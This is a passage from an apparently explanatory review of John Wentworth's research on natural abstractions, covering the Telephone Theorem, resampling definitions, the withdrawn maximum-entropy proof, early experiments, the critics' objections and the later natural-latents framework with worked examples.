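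Local features would have taken far less storage, because each needs a value only for each combination of a variable and its parents. The two chunks of the wooden chair would have required 20,000 numbers plus one multiplier, instead of 10²⁰ numbers. That is about as many as the Bayes net itself requires.

Wentworth had rough arguments for the formula that relied on extra assumptions, and in September 2021 he felt very close to a working program. When another researcher asked whether he meant that only exponential families give good abstractions, he said he hoped to show that they are universal for information at a distance in large, complex systems. The generalised theorem could not show this alone because it assumes that a small summary exists, so he still needed a separate argument for its existence.

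### Redundant information

The Telephone Theorem also yields too many summaries, because a large network has a huge number of sequences of nested blankets, and each may have its own conserved quantities. In February 2022, Wentworth proposed a definition that does not require choosing a sequence.

Wentworth's idea was that a good abstraction is redundant, meaning it can be recovered from many places. One can work out how fast a gear is spinning from any small patch of it, because the average motion of the patch's atoms depends on the rotation. But one can't recover the jiggling of a single atom from the rest of the gear.

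To make this exact, take a set of variables with known values and a known joint distribution. Pick one variable, discard its value, and draw a new value at random from its distribution given all the others. Then do the same with another variable, and continue for a very long time. Redundant information is whatever the final values still reveal about the original ones:

redundant information = I(X⁰; X^∞),

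where X⁰ is the list of starting values and X^∞ the list after endless redrawing. When the procedure discards one patch of the gear, the other patches still show the rotation speed, so the new values have to agree with it. The atom's jiggling disappears the first time its patch comes up.

The procedure is like the game of telephone. If someone tosses a coin and writes down the result with a 10% chance of a mistake, redrawing the coin from the record produces a mismatch one time in ten, and so does redrawing the record from the coin. After ten redraws, about 0.008 bits remain, as with Ann's noisy bit. If the record is always correct, the full bit remains after any number of redraws.

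Wentworth argued that redundant information includes the summaries for every direction. Suppose a quantity survives along some sequence of blankets that do not overlap. In the limit, one can compute it from either of two consecutive blankets. When the procedure redraws a variable in one of them, the other still determines the quantity, so the new value must be consistent with it. Distant parts of the system are therefore independent given a single summary F(X) of everything that survives redrawing, whichever way one measures distance.

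He described the same change of approach to Filan, using the example of the house that broadcasts *The Simpsons* from a directional antenna. One can look for regions that share a lot of information instead of choosing a direction and following the signal. The cone of air in front of the antenna is one such region, and the episode is its abstraction, just as the rotation speed is an abstraction localised to the gear.

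### Limits of the resampling definition

Chan and colleagues identified the redrawing procedure as essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from complicated distributions. Statisticians want the samples to stop depending on the starting point quickly, but Wentworth was interested in the information about the starting point that takes a long time to disappear.

In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, however, the procedure eventually erases all information about the starting values. Suppose 10,000 measurements of a stick each have an error of 1 mm, and each round redraws the length and then all the measurements. The length typically drifts by 0.1 mm after 50 rounds and by 1 mm after 5,000. It is preserved indefinitely only if the number of measurements is infinite, so Wentworth worked with infinitely large systems. The result then depends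 on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first, a question he left for mathematicians to work out.

Chan and colleagues could not confirm that redundant information contains all the telephone summaries, because the published argument was only a sketch. They also showed that the definition can be far too broad. If every variable in a system appears exactly twice, all the system's information counts as redundant, however trivial. Redrawing several variables at a time fixes this example but requires choosing how many to redraw.

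The definition also depends on how one divides the system into variables. Chan and colleagues gave the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information, but a physicist could just as well describe the particles by their centre of mass and their separation, which may share none. Suppose, for illustration, that the centre of mass has variance 100, the separation has variance 1, and the two are independent and normal. The two positions then share 3.3 bits, while the centre of mass and the separation share zero.

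Wentworth replied that physics favours certain variables, because interactions are local and it makes little sense to mix the states of distant places. One reviewer doubted that this resolves the problem, since it is reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass. This is a serious objection to a theory of natural abstractions, because centres of mass are among the most useful summaries in physics.

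### The maximum-entropy conjecture fails

Redundancy gave Wentworth a new way to derive the exponential form. He thought that this, together with the generalised theorem, would let a program calculate abstractions in time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of variables. For 50,000 variables, that is about 10¹⁴ operations, which would take about 20 minutes on a computer that performs 100 billion per second. A million variables would take nearly four months. He considered this too slow for the large models in which he expected interesting results, but he thought the hard part was over.

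In May 2022 he gave two partial arguments for the conjecture in *Maxent and Abstractions*, one based on the Telephone Theorem and one on resampling. He was not fully satisfied with either.

In the telephone argument, each step outwards mixes together the beliefs that the previous blanket would have supported:

P(X | Mₙ₊₁) = Σ P(X | Mₙ) P(Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Mₙ. Mixing distributions can increase uncertainty but not, on average, reduce it. Some averages may stay the same throughout, and Wentworth expected the uncertainty about everything else to keep growing until it reached its maximum. The result would be the maximum-entropy distribution for those fixed averages, which has the exponential form. Ann's noisy bit behaves like this, since beliefs about it drift from 90–10 to 50–50.

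Wentworth called the argument hand-wavy but wrote that he had checked the result by computer in small systems. He noted that the argument deals with only one direction at a time, so it cannot show that the features are sums of local terms. The argument also doesn't limit the number of features, and the exponential form is informative only if there are few. Any distribution over finitely many states with no zero probabilities can be written in that form by giving each state its own feature. A check on small systems would reveal this problem only if it also counted the features.

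The resampling argument treats the starting values X⁰ as the unknown parameters and the final values X as the data. The surviving quantities F(X) contain all the information the final values hold about the starting ones. If F is small and the final values form a sparse Bayes net given the starting values, the generalised theorem applies and most variables must follow the exponential form. Wentworth believed he could prove the sparse-net condition.

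He listed two shortcomings. The exceptions remained, and with approximation, the quantities that survive resampling might not be those that survive at a distance. The missing condition about possible values is also a problem here, because if F(X) never changes, the starting values determine which final values are possible, and the theorem does not cover that case. Physicists have a partial remedy. In very large systems, fixing the total energy exactly usually gives nearly the same predictions for a small part as fixing it only on average.

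In December 2022 Wentworth mentioned a proof of the conjecture in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, a yearly review of his research. By March 2023 he had withdrawn the proof. Chan and colleagues reported that he told them it was wrong, including the step meant to show that the final values still form a sparse net. He put the probability that the whole statement was false at 80%.

The Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem both still held after the other proof was withdrawn. Chan and colleagues wrote out formal proofs of both, leaving only some technical conditions to settle for the generalised theorem, which they also extended to undirected networks. But the withdrawn proof had connected the generalised theorem to abstraction. Without it, Wentworth had no reason to expect that a few local features could replace the table, and he was no longer sure the theorem was relevant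 to his project.

### Useful concepts live at finite distances

The theorems that survived concern infinite distances, but Chan and colleagues argued that most useful concepts do not. For example, someone a few feet from a gear can see how fast it is turning, but that information is lost in the noise by the time it reaches another galaxy or the end of the universe. A theory that keeps only the information that survives over infinite distances would leave out the gear's rotation, which is one of Wentworth's favourite examples of an abstraction.

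Suppose Ann's message has a third, "durable" bit, which each person flips only one time in a million. After 1,000 steps it still carries 0.99 bits of information, and anyone in that part of the line would want to know it. After a million steps it carries 0.013 bits, and in the limit it carries nothing. The theorem therefore puts it in the same category as the noisy bit, which is almost useless after ten steps.

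Tracking the total information along the line still reveals the durable bit. The total starts at 3 bits, drops to about 2 within 30 steps, stays near 2 past the thousandth step, and reaches about 1 after a million. Chan and colleagues suggested looking for abstractions on plateaus like the one at 2 bits. The limit theorems do not address whether real systems have clear plateaus or lose information smoothly at every scale. A reader of the original post had also proposed describing how far information travels, in orders of magnitude, instead of asking only whether it travels forever.

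In their appendix, Chan and colleagues sketched an unpublished result by Wentworth that applies to finite systems. The argument starts with n variables that together carry information about some target Y, and removes them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed the uncertainty in Y, so at some stage the largest loss from removing any one variable must be at most that uncertainty divided by n. With 10 bits of uncertainty and 1,000 variables, this is a hundredth of a bit. The variables left at that stage are redundant about Y, because removing any one of them loses almost no information about it.

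The result does not guarantee that any information about Y is left. If ten variables each hold one bit of Y and the other 990 are pure noise, the procedure removes those ten first and then reaches a plateau at zero information.

Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to handle finite distances and approximation, and admitted that the work was harder than he had expected. He later wrote in *The Plan − 2024 Update* that poor handling of approximation had been the biggest problem with his mathematics before natural latents.

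### Nothing proves that summaries are small

None of these theorems establishes abstractability, the claim that summaries are much smaller than the systems they describe. The Telephone Theorem also applies to a chain that preserves everything. A one-terabyte hard disk keeps eight trillion bits almost unchanged from one day to the next, so the information that survives a week is about as large as the disk's contents. For a gas in a box, three numbers survive. The theorem covers both cases and does not predict which is typical.

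Wentworth had sometimes made a stronger claim, citing the Telephone Theorem as a reason to think that distant parts of a system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary. Chan and colleagues called this false. When Wentworth published the resampling definition, he wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven", though he acknowledged that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Chan and colleagues objected that the low dimension is the whole content of the claim. One reader of the original post had raised the related doubt that every pixel a person sees counts as information from a distance, yet the person's model of the world is much smaller than all that information.

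The mathematics also defined only the complete summary, without dividing it into separate concepts such as rotation speed and temperature, so it did not support Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. Chan and colleagues thought examples and experiments were better evidence for both claims than the theorems were.

Wentworth conceded the point about size. He said he had been overexcited and that intuitions from physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints implied a small summary. In hindsight, he thought this was arguably not true in general.

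## The attempts of 2022 and the dispute over missing experiments

In 2022, while still working on the maximum-entropy proof he later withdrew, Wentworth tried to compute natural abstractions in two new systems. The attempt in Conway's Game of Life failed, but the one in an image-generating neural network went well, by his account. He gave each a single sentence in *The Plan − 2022 Update* and said there that he had written up neither. The few other details come from his replies to readers.

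### The Game of Life

The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* describes it as a zero-player game, because the starting grid determines everything that follows.

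People easily recognise some of the patterns that appear. A glider, for example, is a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Recording every cell of a 100-by-100 grid takes 10,000 bits, but if the grid contains only a glider, recording its position, direction and stage of movement takes about 17 bits. The game is therefore a good test of whether a program finds summaries that are small and familiar to people.

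Wentworth wrote that he and Jeffery Andrade had both tried, and that it "basically did not work". He did not say what method they used, how large the grid was or what came out. A reader asked which abstractions they had been looking for and how the calculation had failed, but Wentworth addressed only the reader's other questions. The program may have been too slow to finish, or it may have finished and missed the gliders. Only missing the gliders would count against his definition of a summary.

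The resampling definition, which he had published that February, shows how awkward the calculation can be. If every cell at every step is a variable, 50 steps on a 20-by-20 grid give 20,400 variables, including the starting grid. The procedure redraws one cell's value at a time, given all the others. After the start, nine cells from the previous step determine each cell, so the new value always equals the old one. A starting cell can change only if the change makes no difference to the next step, as when a lone live cell would have died anyway. The whole history from the first step onwards therefore stays the same after any number of redraws, so the procedure summarises almost nothing.

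Adding noise helps a little. Suppose each cell breaks the rule one time in a hundred. If a stray live cell appears in an empty area, it has a 99% chance of vanishing the first time the procedure redraws it. A cell in a glider is much less likely to change, because changing it would break the rule in several places at once, and each break multiplies the odds against the change by 99. With three breaks, the odds are about 970,000 to one. But cells in shapeless debris are just as unlikely to change, so the procedure would keep a lot of trivial detail along with the gliders.

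A researcher could instead treat only the final grid as the system. To redraw a cell, the program would then have to count how many starting grids lead to the final grid with that cell live, and how many with it dead. This is the same problem as adding up the noise, and a 20-by-20 grid has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible starting grids, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰.

Other explanations for the failure are also conjecture. Wentworth's linear method relies on small changes, but a cell is either live or dead and cannot change slightly. The Telephone Theorem relies on constraints, and the game has no obvious equivalent of energy. Even the number of live cells changes, since three in an L shape become a block of four at the next step. A glider also carries information only until it hits something, so it may matter a great deal at a moderate distance but not in the limit of large distance.

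According to Wikipedia, the game is also Turing complete, meaning that it can simulate any computer. On an unlimited grid, no program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. For the same reason, an exact long-range summary is probably impossible in general. But a random grid rarely contains a working computer, so this limit is unlikely to have been the practical obstacle.

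### "Local" abstractions in an image generator

In March 2023 Wentworth described his experiments of the previous summer as relatively simple checks on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks were small, and the checks were based on information at a distance rather than on resampling.

In a reply to a reader, Wentworth described what appears to be the same experiment. A generative network turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. He computed the Jacobian of the image with respect to the latent vector and took its singular value decomposition. A singular value near zero marks a direction in which small changes to the latent vector barely move the image.

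An invented miniature shows why those directions are interesting. An image has two pixels on the left and two on the right, and the network computes their brightness from three latent numbers, s, u and v:

L₁ = 3s + u, L₂ = 3s − u,
R₁ = 3s + v, R₂ = 3s − v.

Here s might be the thickness of the pen stroke, while u and v each describe a detail of one side. The image could in principle change in four independent directions, with singular values 6, 1.4, 1.4 and 0. The largest value is for brightening all four pixels together. The zero is for brightening the left side while darkening the right, which this network cannot do because both sides always have the same average brightness, 3s. This equality is a deterministic constraint of the kind in the Telephone Theorem, and s is the information that the two sides share.

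The calculation is local because the Jacobian describes only small changes around one image. It is close to the method Wentworth proposed for finite-element models in April 2021, and it suits a generative network much better than a chaotic gas. The network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so small errors don't have time to grow until they wrap around. This may be why the image experiment worked and the Game of Life experiment did not, although he never said so.

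If the latent vector has 20 numbers, at least 764 of the 784 directions in an MNIST image must have a singular value of zero, however the network was trained, so finding few directions of change would not be impressive in itself. It is more informative to see which directions remain and whether distant parts of the image depend on the same ones. Even then, the Jacobian describes what the network learned from the digits, which need not match the summaries in the world that produced those digits.

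Wentworth later indicated roughly what he had meant by "quite well". In late 2023 and early 2024, he and a collaborator spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would let users change natural parts of a generated picture. It did not work very well, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake. When a reader asked how this fit with the success of 2022, he answered that both attempts had worked about equally well, but his standards had risen. In 2022 he had been satisfied if he could "move any stuff in any natural way at all", whereas the editor was supposed to do things like moving one person's head.

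By that standard, the experiment is weak evidence for the hypothesis. It suggests that a linear calculation can find some sensible directions of change in a small network. Without published images, singular values or a comparison with another method, nobody else can judge how sensible those directions were.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The same update recorded that Wentworth had missed a forecast. A year earlier, in *The Plan*, he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, while he moved on to other things. This was the third time he had described experiments as coming soon.

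| Date | Plan or forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | At least six months of work on tools to test the hypothesis | A method for linear systems, then two theorems |
| September 2021 | "Very close" to a program that takes a simulation and returns its abstractions | No such program by December 2022 |
| December 2021 | Efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | "Basically didn't happen" |
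| December 2022 | Next step: implement the algorithms implied by the maximum-entropy proof | He had withdrawn the proof by March 2023 |

Wentworth committed time to the work in April 2021 and kept that commitment. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* set no date for results. The forecast in the September update is harder to defend, because the program depended on a formula he had not proved.

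Wentworth thought that things were going fairly well. He had privately expected his research programme to take about eight years, with three for the core concepts and five for getting them to work in practice, so he considered a delay of several months small. He judged that practice had gone "mildly slower than expected" and theory considerably faster. He added that this combination can be a warning sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but he was not yet worried.

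Difficulty was only part of the reason for the delay. He wrote that he had spent less time than planned on both theory and practice because he had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of 2022. He had also been training new researchers and writing introductory arguments about alignment. The missed deadline is therefore weaker evidence about the difficulty of the mathematics than it would be if he had worked on the algorithms all year.

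### The argument for theory first

*The Plan* explains why Wentworth was willing to wait. He thought alignment researchers were still too confused about basic concepts for trial and error to help, just as no number of website experiments will make a company profitable if it measures the wrong thing. He also compared the problem to the move from medieval castles to skyscrapers. Builders got there through better materials and a theory of structures rather than by making stone towers a little taller each time, and most of the useful experiments were on single beams and columns.

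The argument is aimed at people who wanted to improve alignment techniques directly, and it leaves plenty of room for experiments on abstraction. Wentworth expected most of the work of understanding to go into making theory work in practice, and wrote that if a theory fails there, "then we're still confused". He also credited failed attempts to build amplifiers with producing the first decent understanding of semiconductors. By that reasoning, a proper explanation of why two people's attempts with the Game of Life failed could have been one of the more useful results of 2022.

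He had also complained that pure theory was slow. In May 2022 he told Filan that Claude Shannon, a once-in-a-generation genius, had spent ten years working out the handful of concepts behind information theory, and that alignment researchers needed a faster feedback loop. He still spent most of his time on theory. In the December update he explained that he could run a computational experiment and explore its results in a few days, or a couple of weeks at most, while developing the next piece of theory took far longer, and that he had learned what he needed for the time being from the two experiments.

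This is a fair description of how a researcher's time is divided, but it makes the lack of experiments harder to excuse. If a test takes two weeks, testing more of the simple systems that his linear method could already handle would have taken little time. Writing up the image experiment would have taken time too, though probably much less than the theory it was meant to inform.

### What the critics wanted

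In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner made the lack of experiments one of their main criticisms in *Natural Abstractions*. There had been no major empirical test, though Wentworth had announced the project almost two years earlier and had begun work on abstraction more than three years earlier. They found this worrying because he had developed the theory to make tests possible and regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. They were not sure that he was much closer to a test than when he started.

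They also thought others were already making progress on the question. Their argument depends on distinguishing the "universality hypothesis", that many learners acquire similar abstractions, from the "redundant information hypothesis", that Wentworth's mathematics correctly describes those abstractions. A researcher can study universality by training several networks and comparing them, without an algorithm that computes summaries from a simulation.

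Such comparisons gave mixed results. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, and they learn to classify examples in a similar order. Researchers can often translate the internal activity of one network into that of another. But Li and colleagues found in 2014 that some features appear in one network and not in others. McCoy, Min and Linzen found in 2019 that copies of the language model BERT from separate training runs behaved differently on new tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reported in 2023 that networks learning a type of algebra problem acquired different representations in different orders, even when the networks had the same design and received their training data in the same order.

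The evidence from animals is similarly mixed. Chan and colleagues quoted a survey by Jan Kirchner, who reported that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. These neurons form pinwheel patterns across the visual part of the brain in some species but not others.

In the 2022 interview, Filan had also raised with Wentworth the finding that neural networks take longer to memorise images of random pixels with random labels than to learn from real pictures. He thought this might mean that unnatural abstractions are harder to find. The finding is suggestive, but networks could learn structure more easily than noise without learning the same structure that people use.

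All of these studies bear on convergence, the part of the hypothesis that matters most for alignment, and Wentworth had no published experiment on it. They do not show that the shared features are the ones relevant at a distance. Two networks might share features because they have similar designs and training data, and only an independent calculation of the summaries could rule that out. The critics were right that researchers could run useful tests before the theory was complete, but the test Wentworth originally proposed needed an algorithm he lacked.

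### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth accepted much of the review. On experiments, he replied that he already had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it would be clear to outsiders. He was still working out details for which, he said, it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. He ran experiments when they would help him find the right answers quickly, not to produce an impressive result that would stand up to criticism.

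One of the critics' objections supports Wentworth's point about measurement. They noted that the theory covers how much information a system holds, but not how the system encodes it. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function gives every input x a different output y, then y contains all the information in x, but nobody can work out x from y. Two learners could therefore hold the same information in forms that no one could translate into each other. An experimenter who looks inside a network needs to know which forms count as a match, and Wentworth said that this problem had been his main work for the past month.

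The critics argued that interpretability researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so they can learn what its internal activity means by tracing how the network transforms those inputs. Wentworth answered that every neural network is already a fully specified circuit with known inputs, so if those were enough, interpretability would already be solved. He thought the method had worked on small circuits such as edge detectors but failed in the later layers of image networks. One reviewer agreed that the method had not yet scaled, but was unsure how Wentworth's theory would help in practice.

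They also differed about how much precision research needs. Wentworth thought academic habits push people to defend their results when they should be looking for better ones. The reviewer agreed that this happens but warned of the opposite failure, in which people think about important problems for years without producing any concrete result that others can use.

The history of the maximum-entropy conjecture partly supports both sides. A large experiment in early 2023 might have relied on a proof that Wentworth was about to withdraw, but a few harder examples might have exposed the mistake earlier. Chan and colleagues did not find the mistake by experiment either, but they asked for precise statements to catch errors of this kind. They pointed out that one counterexample is enough to refute a precise claim, whereas a critic of a vague claim has to refute every possible reading of it.

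The critics were also sceptical of leaving the remaining work to others. Wentworth had left the details of his resampling argument to mathematicians, much as he had hoped engineers would apply his algorithms. No mathematician had come forward, and his two theorems of 2021 had no formal proofs until the critics wrote them about a year and a half later. Wentworth welcomed their suggestions for experiments and said his MNIST checks had been similar in spirit.

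### Later views

In a later assessment of the review, Jenner still agreed with its criticisms but regretted that the three reviewers had not made their overall disagreement clearer. The exchange in the comments had made the two sides look close, although he still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than his own view. He was also unsure how useful the review had been, because people had since discussed natural abstractions much less. He suggested several possible reasons for the decline, none of which involved an experiment that went against the hypothesis: Wentworth was writing less about the subject and had stopped mentoring in a training programme for junior researchers, newer areas such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities had drawn attention away, and some people might have quietly become more pessimistic.

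Wentworth continued to put theory first. At the end of 2024, a reader reminded him of his remark about theory losing touch with reality and said that most of the difficulty might lie in getting good results from deep learning. Wentworth replied that he tended to worry more about the opposite problem, that findings about present-day networks might not apply to later ones, in which case only evidence from other systems would last. This is a good reason to look for general principles but a less persuasive one for skipping tests on current networks, because a principle that holds for all learners should hold for them too.

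His next annual report, *The Plan − 2025 Update*, includes both approaches. The "territory-first" part looks for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions suit them. For example, chaos makes energy a suitable abstraction for a gas. The "mind-first" part starts from a neural network trained on real-world data.

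## Natural latents, the definition that replaced the earlier ones

The territory-first work uses a definition that Wentworth and his regular collaborator David Lorell published in late 2023 in *Natural Latents: The Math*. A latent variable, or latent, helps explain observations but isn't observed directly. For example, a coin's bias is a latent that helps explain the results of its flips. A natural latent contains all the information that the parts of a system share and none that belongs to only one part. Applying the definition doesn't require choosing a sequence of nested blankets, following it to infinity or redrawing variables forever.

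*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical companion post, starts with two drawings. Alice covers a page with random green and purple lines. She gives Bob a copy that has only the green lines, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures because anyone can read them off either picture, and someone who knows them learns nothing about Bob's purple lines by looking at Alice's.

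### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, and let Λ (lambda) be a latent. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy requires that either part alone is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Each condition is easy to satisfy on its own. A latent that copies all of X₁ satisfies mediation, and a constant satisfies redundancy. Satisfying both is much harder, because mediation sets a minimum on what Λ contains and redundancy sets a maximum.

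Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, measure the errors in bits:

mediation error = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ),
redundancy errors = H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂).

The mediation error is the information that the parts still share once you know Λ. H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once you know X₁. The 2023 version had a weaker requirement for systems with many parts, since the latent only had to be recoverable when any single part was missing.

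### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, and its bias, the probability of heads, is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. X₁ is the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Once you know the bias, seeing one half doesn't help you predict the other, so the mediation error is zero. You can also estimate the bias well from either half. If the bias is 0.6, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.022, so the two will usually agree to within a few hundredths.

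H(Λ | X₁) is not a useful measure of the redundancy error here, because no finite number of flips determines the bias exactly. A less strict measure is I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), the information that the second half of the flips adds about the bias once the first is known. By a rough calculation that is not in the posts, 500 flips give about 3.9 bits of information about the bias and 1,000 flips give about 4.4, so the error is about half a bit.

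More flips do not reduce the error. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) points out that, for a biased die, a second batch of the same size halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however much data came before. But the information in each half grows by about one bit for every fourfold increase in flips, so the error shrinks as a share of that information.

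With too few flips, there is no natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of three flips, each treated as a separate part. One flip holds at most one bit, so a latent recoverable from the first flip would have to be nearly equivalent to that flip's outcome, which the other two flips do not reveal. Grouping flips into large batches solves this, and Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same step for most systems with many similar parts.

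The obvious summary of the flips, the exact number of heads in all 1,000, fails badly because someone who knows it and the number of heads in the first half can subtract to get the number in the second half. Knowing the total therefore makes the halves more dependent. By the same rough calculation, the mediation error is about 4.6 bits, more than the 3.4 bits the halves share to begin with. *Natural Latents: The Math* avoids this by drawing a value for the bias at random from those that fit the flips. The random error in that value is small but enough to hide the exact count. The post warns that overlooking this point leads to the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents.

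### Why one mind's latent fits into another's

The main theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and another latent of the same system, Γ (gamma), satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Γ.

The exact case has a short proof. By redundancy, Γ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. So given Λ, Γ has only one possible value.

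With errors, the argument becomes a sum. Let m be the mediation error of Λ and r the larger redundancy error of Γ. Then

H(Γ | Λ) = I(Γ; X₁ | Λ) + H(Γ | Λ, X₁),
I(Γ; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ m + r,
H(Γ | Λ, X₁) ≤ H(Γ | X₁) ≤ r,

and therefore H(Γ | Λ) ≤ m + 2r. Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with diagrams. In their numerical example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Here Λ is the bias and Γ is the majority in the first batch. The second batch usually has the same majority, unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. It leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Γ on average, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines Γ to within 0.12 bits. The first batch leaves no uncertainty at all about its own majority, so counting the two redundancy errors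 separately lowers the bound to 0.058.

The definition can be applied to two minds with different concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's is natural, hers satisfies redundancy, so his determines hers. Alice can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob can translate in both directions.

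No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could always use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. This converse is the stronger argument for the definition, because anyone who wants the guarantee has to accept both conditions.

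The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. Bob must explain everything the two parts have in common, so the guarantee does not cover a learner that ignores some of the connections between them. The agents must also divide the world into the same parts and agree in their predictions. Like the earlier theorems, this one is about information and does not show that anyone could carry out the translation in practice.

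Alice and Bob could agree on almost everything they are likely to see and still lack a common natural latent. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes two distributions that are close by the usual information-theoretic measure, yet a latent that is natural for one may not be natural for the other. About 50 bits of evidence, as much as in 50 tosses of a fair coin, can turn one distribution into the other.

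### Summaries at finite distances

The earlier theorems described what survives in the limit but gave no bound on the error at any finite distance. The new theorem applies at any distance, allowing for whatever errors the latent has there. Ann's whispered message illustrates the difference. It contains a clear bit that is repeated perfectly, a noisy bit, and a durable bit that is repeated almost perfectly.

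Let X₁ be Ann's message and X₂ what the 1,000th listener hears. The clear and durable bits together are a very good natural latent, because they account for practically everything the two messages share and the listener's version leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about them. After a million steps, the clear bit alone is the natural latent, because including the durable bit would produce a redundancy error of 0.99 bits, while leaving it out produces a mediation error of 0.013 bits.

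Wentworth and Lorell call the general pattern timescale separation. Over some number of steps, part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same and the rest becomes unpredictable. The part that stays the same is then an approximate natural latent between the start and the end. But the split is not this clean at every timescale. After 100,000 steps, neither keeping nor dropping Ann's durable bit gives a good approximation, since the error is 0.44 bits if it is kept and 0.56 bits if it is dropped.

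The new definition therefore resolves the complaint that useful concepts occur at finite distances. But summaries can still be large. For the hard disk, the natural latent from one week to the next is nearly everything stored on it.

### Finding a latent by redrawing once

In the first posts, Wentworth and Lorell thought of a plausible latent, such as a bias or a temperature, and then checked that it met the conditions. In 2024 they gave a way to construct one from the distribution alone, in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. Where the 2022 definition redrew variables endlessly, the new method redraws each part once, all at the same time, using the original values of the others:

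P(X′ | X) = Πᵢ P(X′ᵢ | every part of X except Xᵢ).

The list of redrawn values, X′, is the candidate latent. Suppose the parts are three batches of 500 rolls of a biased die. To redraw the first batch, one picks a bias that fits the 1,000 rolls in the other two and generates 500 new rolls with it. The new batch has nearly the same bias as the old one, but its individual rolls are unrelated to the old rolls. The same is true of the other two batches, so X′ contains no information about the original rolls except their bias.

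The post proves that if some latent of at least three parts meets the conditions with small errors, then X′ does too. The redundancy error of X′ is at most nine times one of those errors plus seven times the other, and its mediation error is no larger. So if X′ has large errors, no latent has very small ones. Wentworth and Lorell had not found a proof for two parts, but thought that one would probably give much smaller factors.

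They then tested the method on a normal distribution with 24 variables and a known latent. The program takes the covariances of the observed variables and returns the covariances of the latent. The errors they report exactly match those of a system in which every variable equals a standard normal latent plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Error, in bits | Known latent | X′ |
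|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, using one variable | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, using all but one | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

X′ does about as well as the latent that generated the data, and the program did not need that latent as input. This test improves on the 2021 experiment, which had no known answer to compare with. But the theorem permits an error of at least 15 bits for X′ in this system, so the test could hardly have contradicted the theorem. The test is better evidence that the true factors are much smaller than nine and seven.

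The known latent is not very natural in the strict sense. One variable gives 1.2 bits of information about it and all 24 together give 3.3, so the error is the difference, 2.1 bits. Grouping the variables into two sets of 12 would reduce the error to 0.49 bits, close to the half bit in the coin example.

The method has two practical drawbacks. X′ has as many variables as X, so someone still has to compress it into a usable summary. Redrawing one chunk of a simulation given distant ones also requires the same sum over noise that blocked the project in 2021, except in easy cases such as normal distributions.

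### The $500 problem

Wentworth and Lorell had been using two versions of redundancy. A stochastic natural latent may contain some randomness of its own, as long as X₂ adds almost no information about it once X₁ is known, and vice versa. A deterministic one must be almost fully recoverable from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A reader illustrated the difference with a foggy mirror and goose pimples, both of which depend on the temperature of a room. If each gives nearly all the information about the temperature that the other does, the temperature is a stochastic natural latent, even though neither determines its exact value. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the deterministic version would be roughly whether the room is at a temperature at which the mirror fogs.

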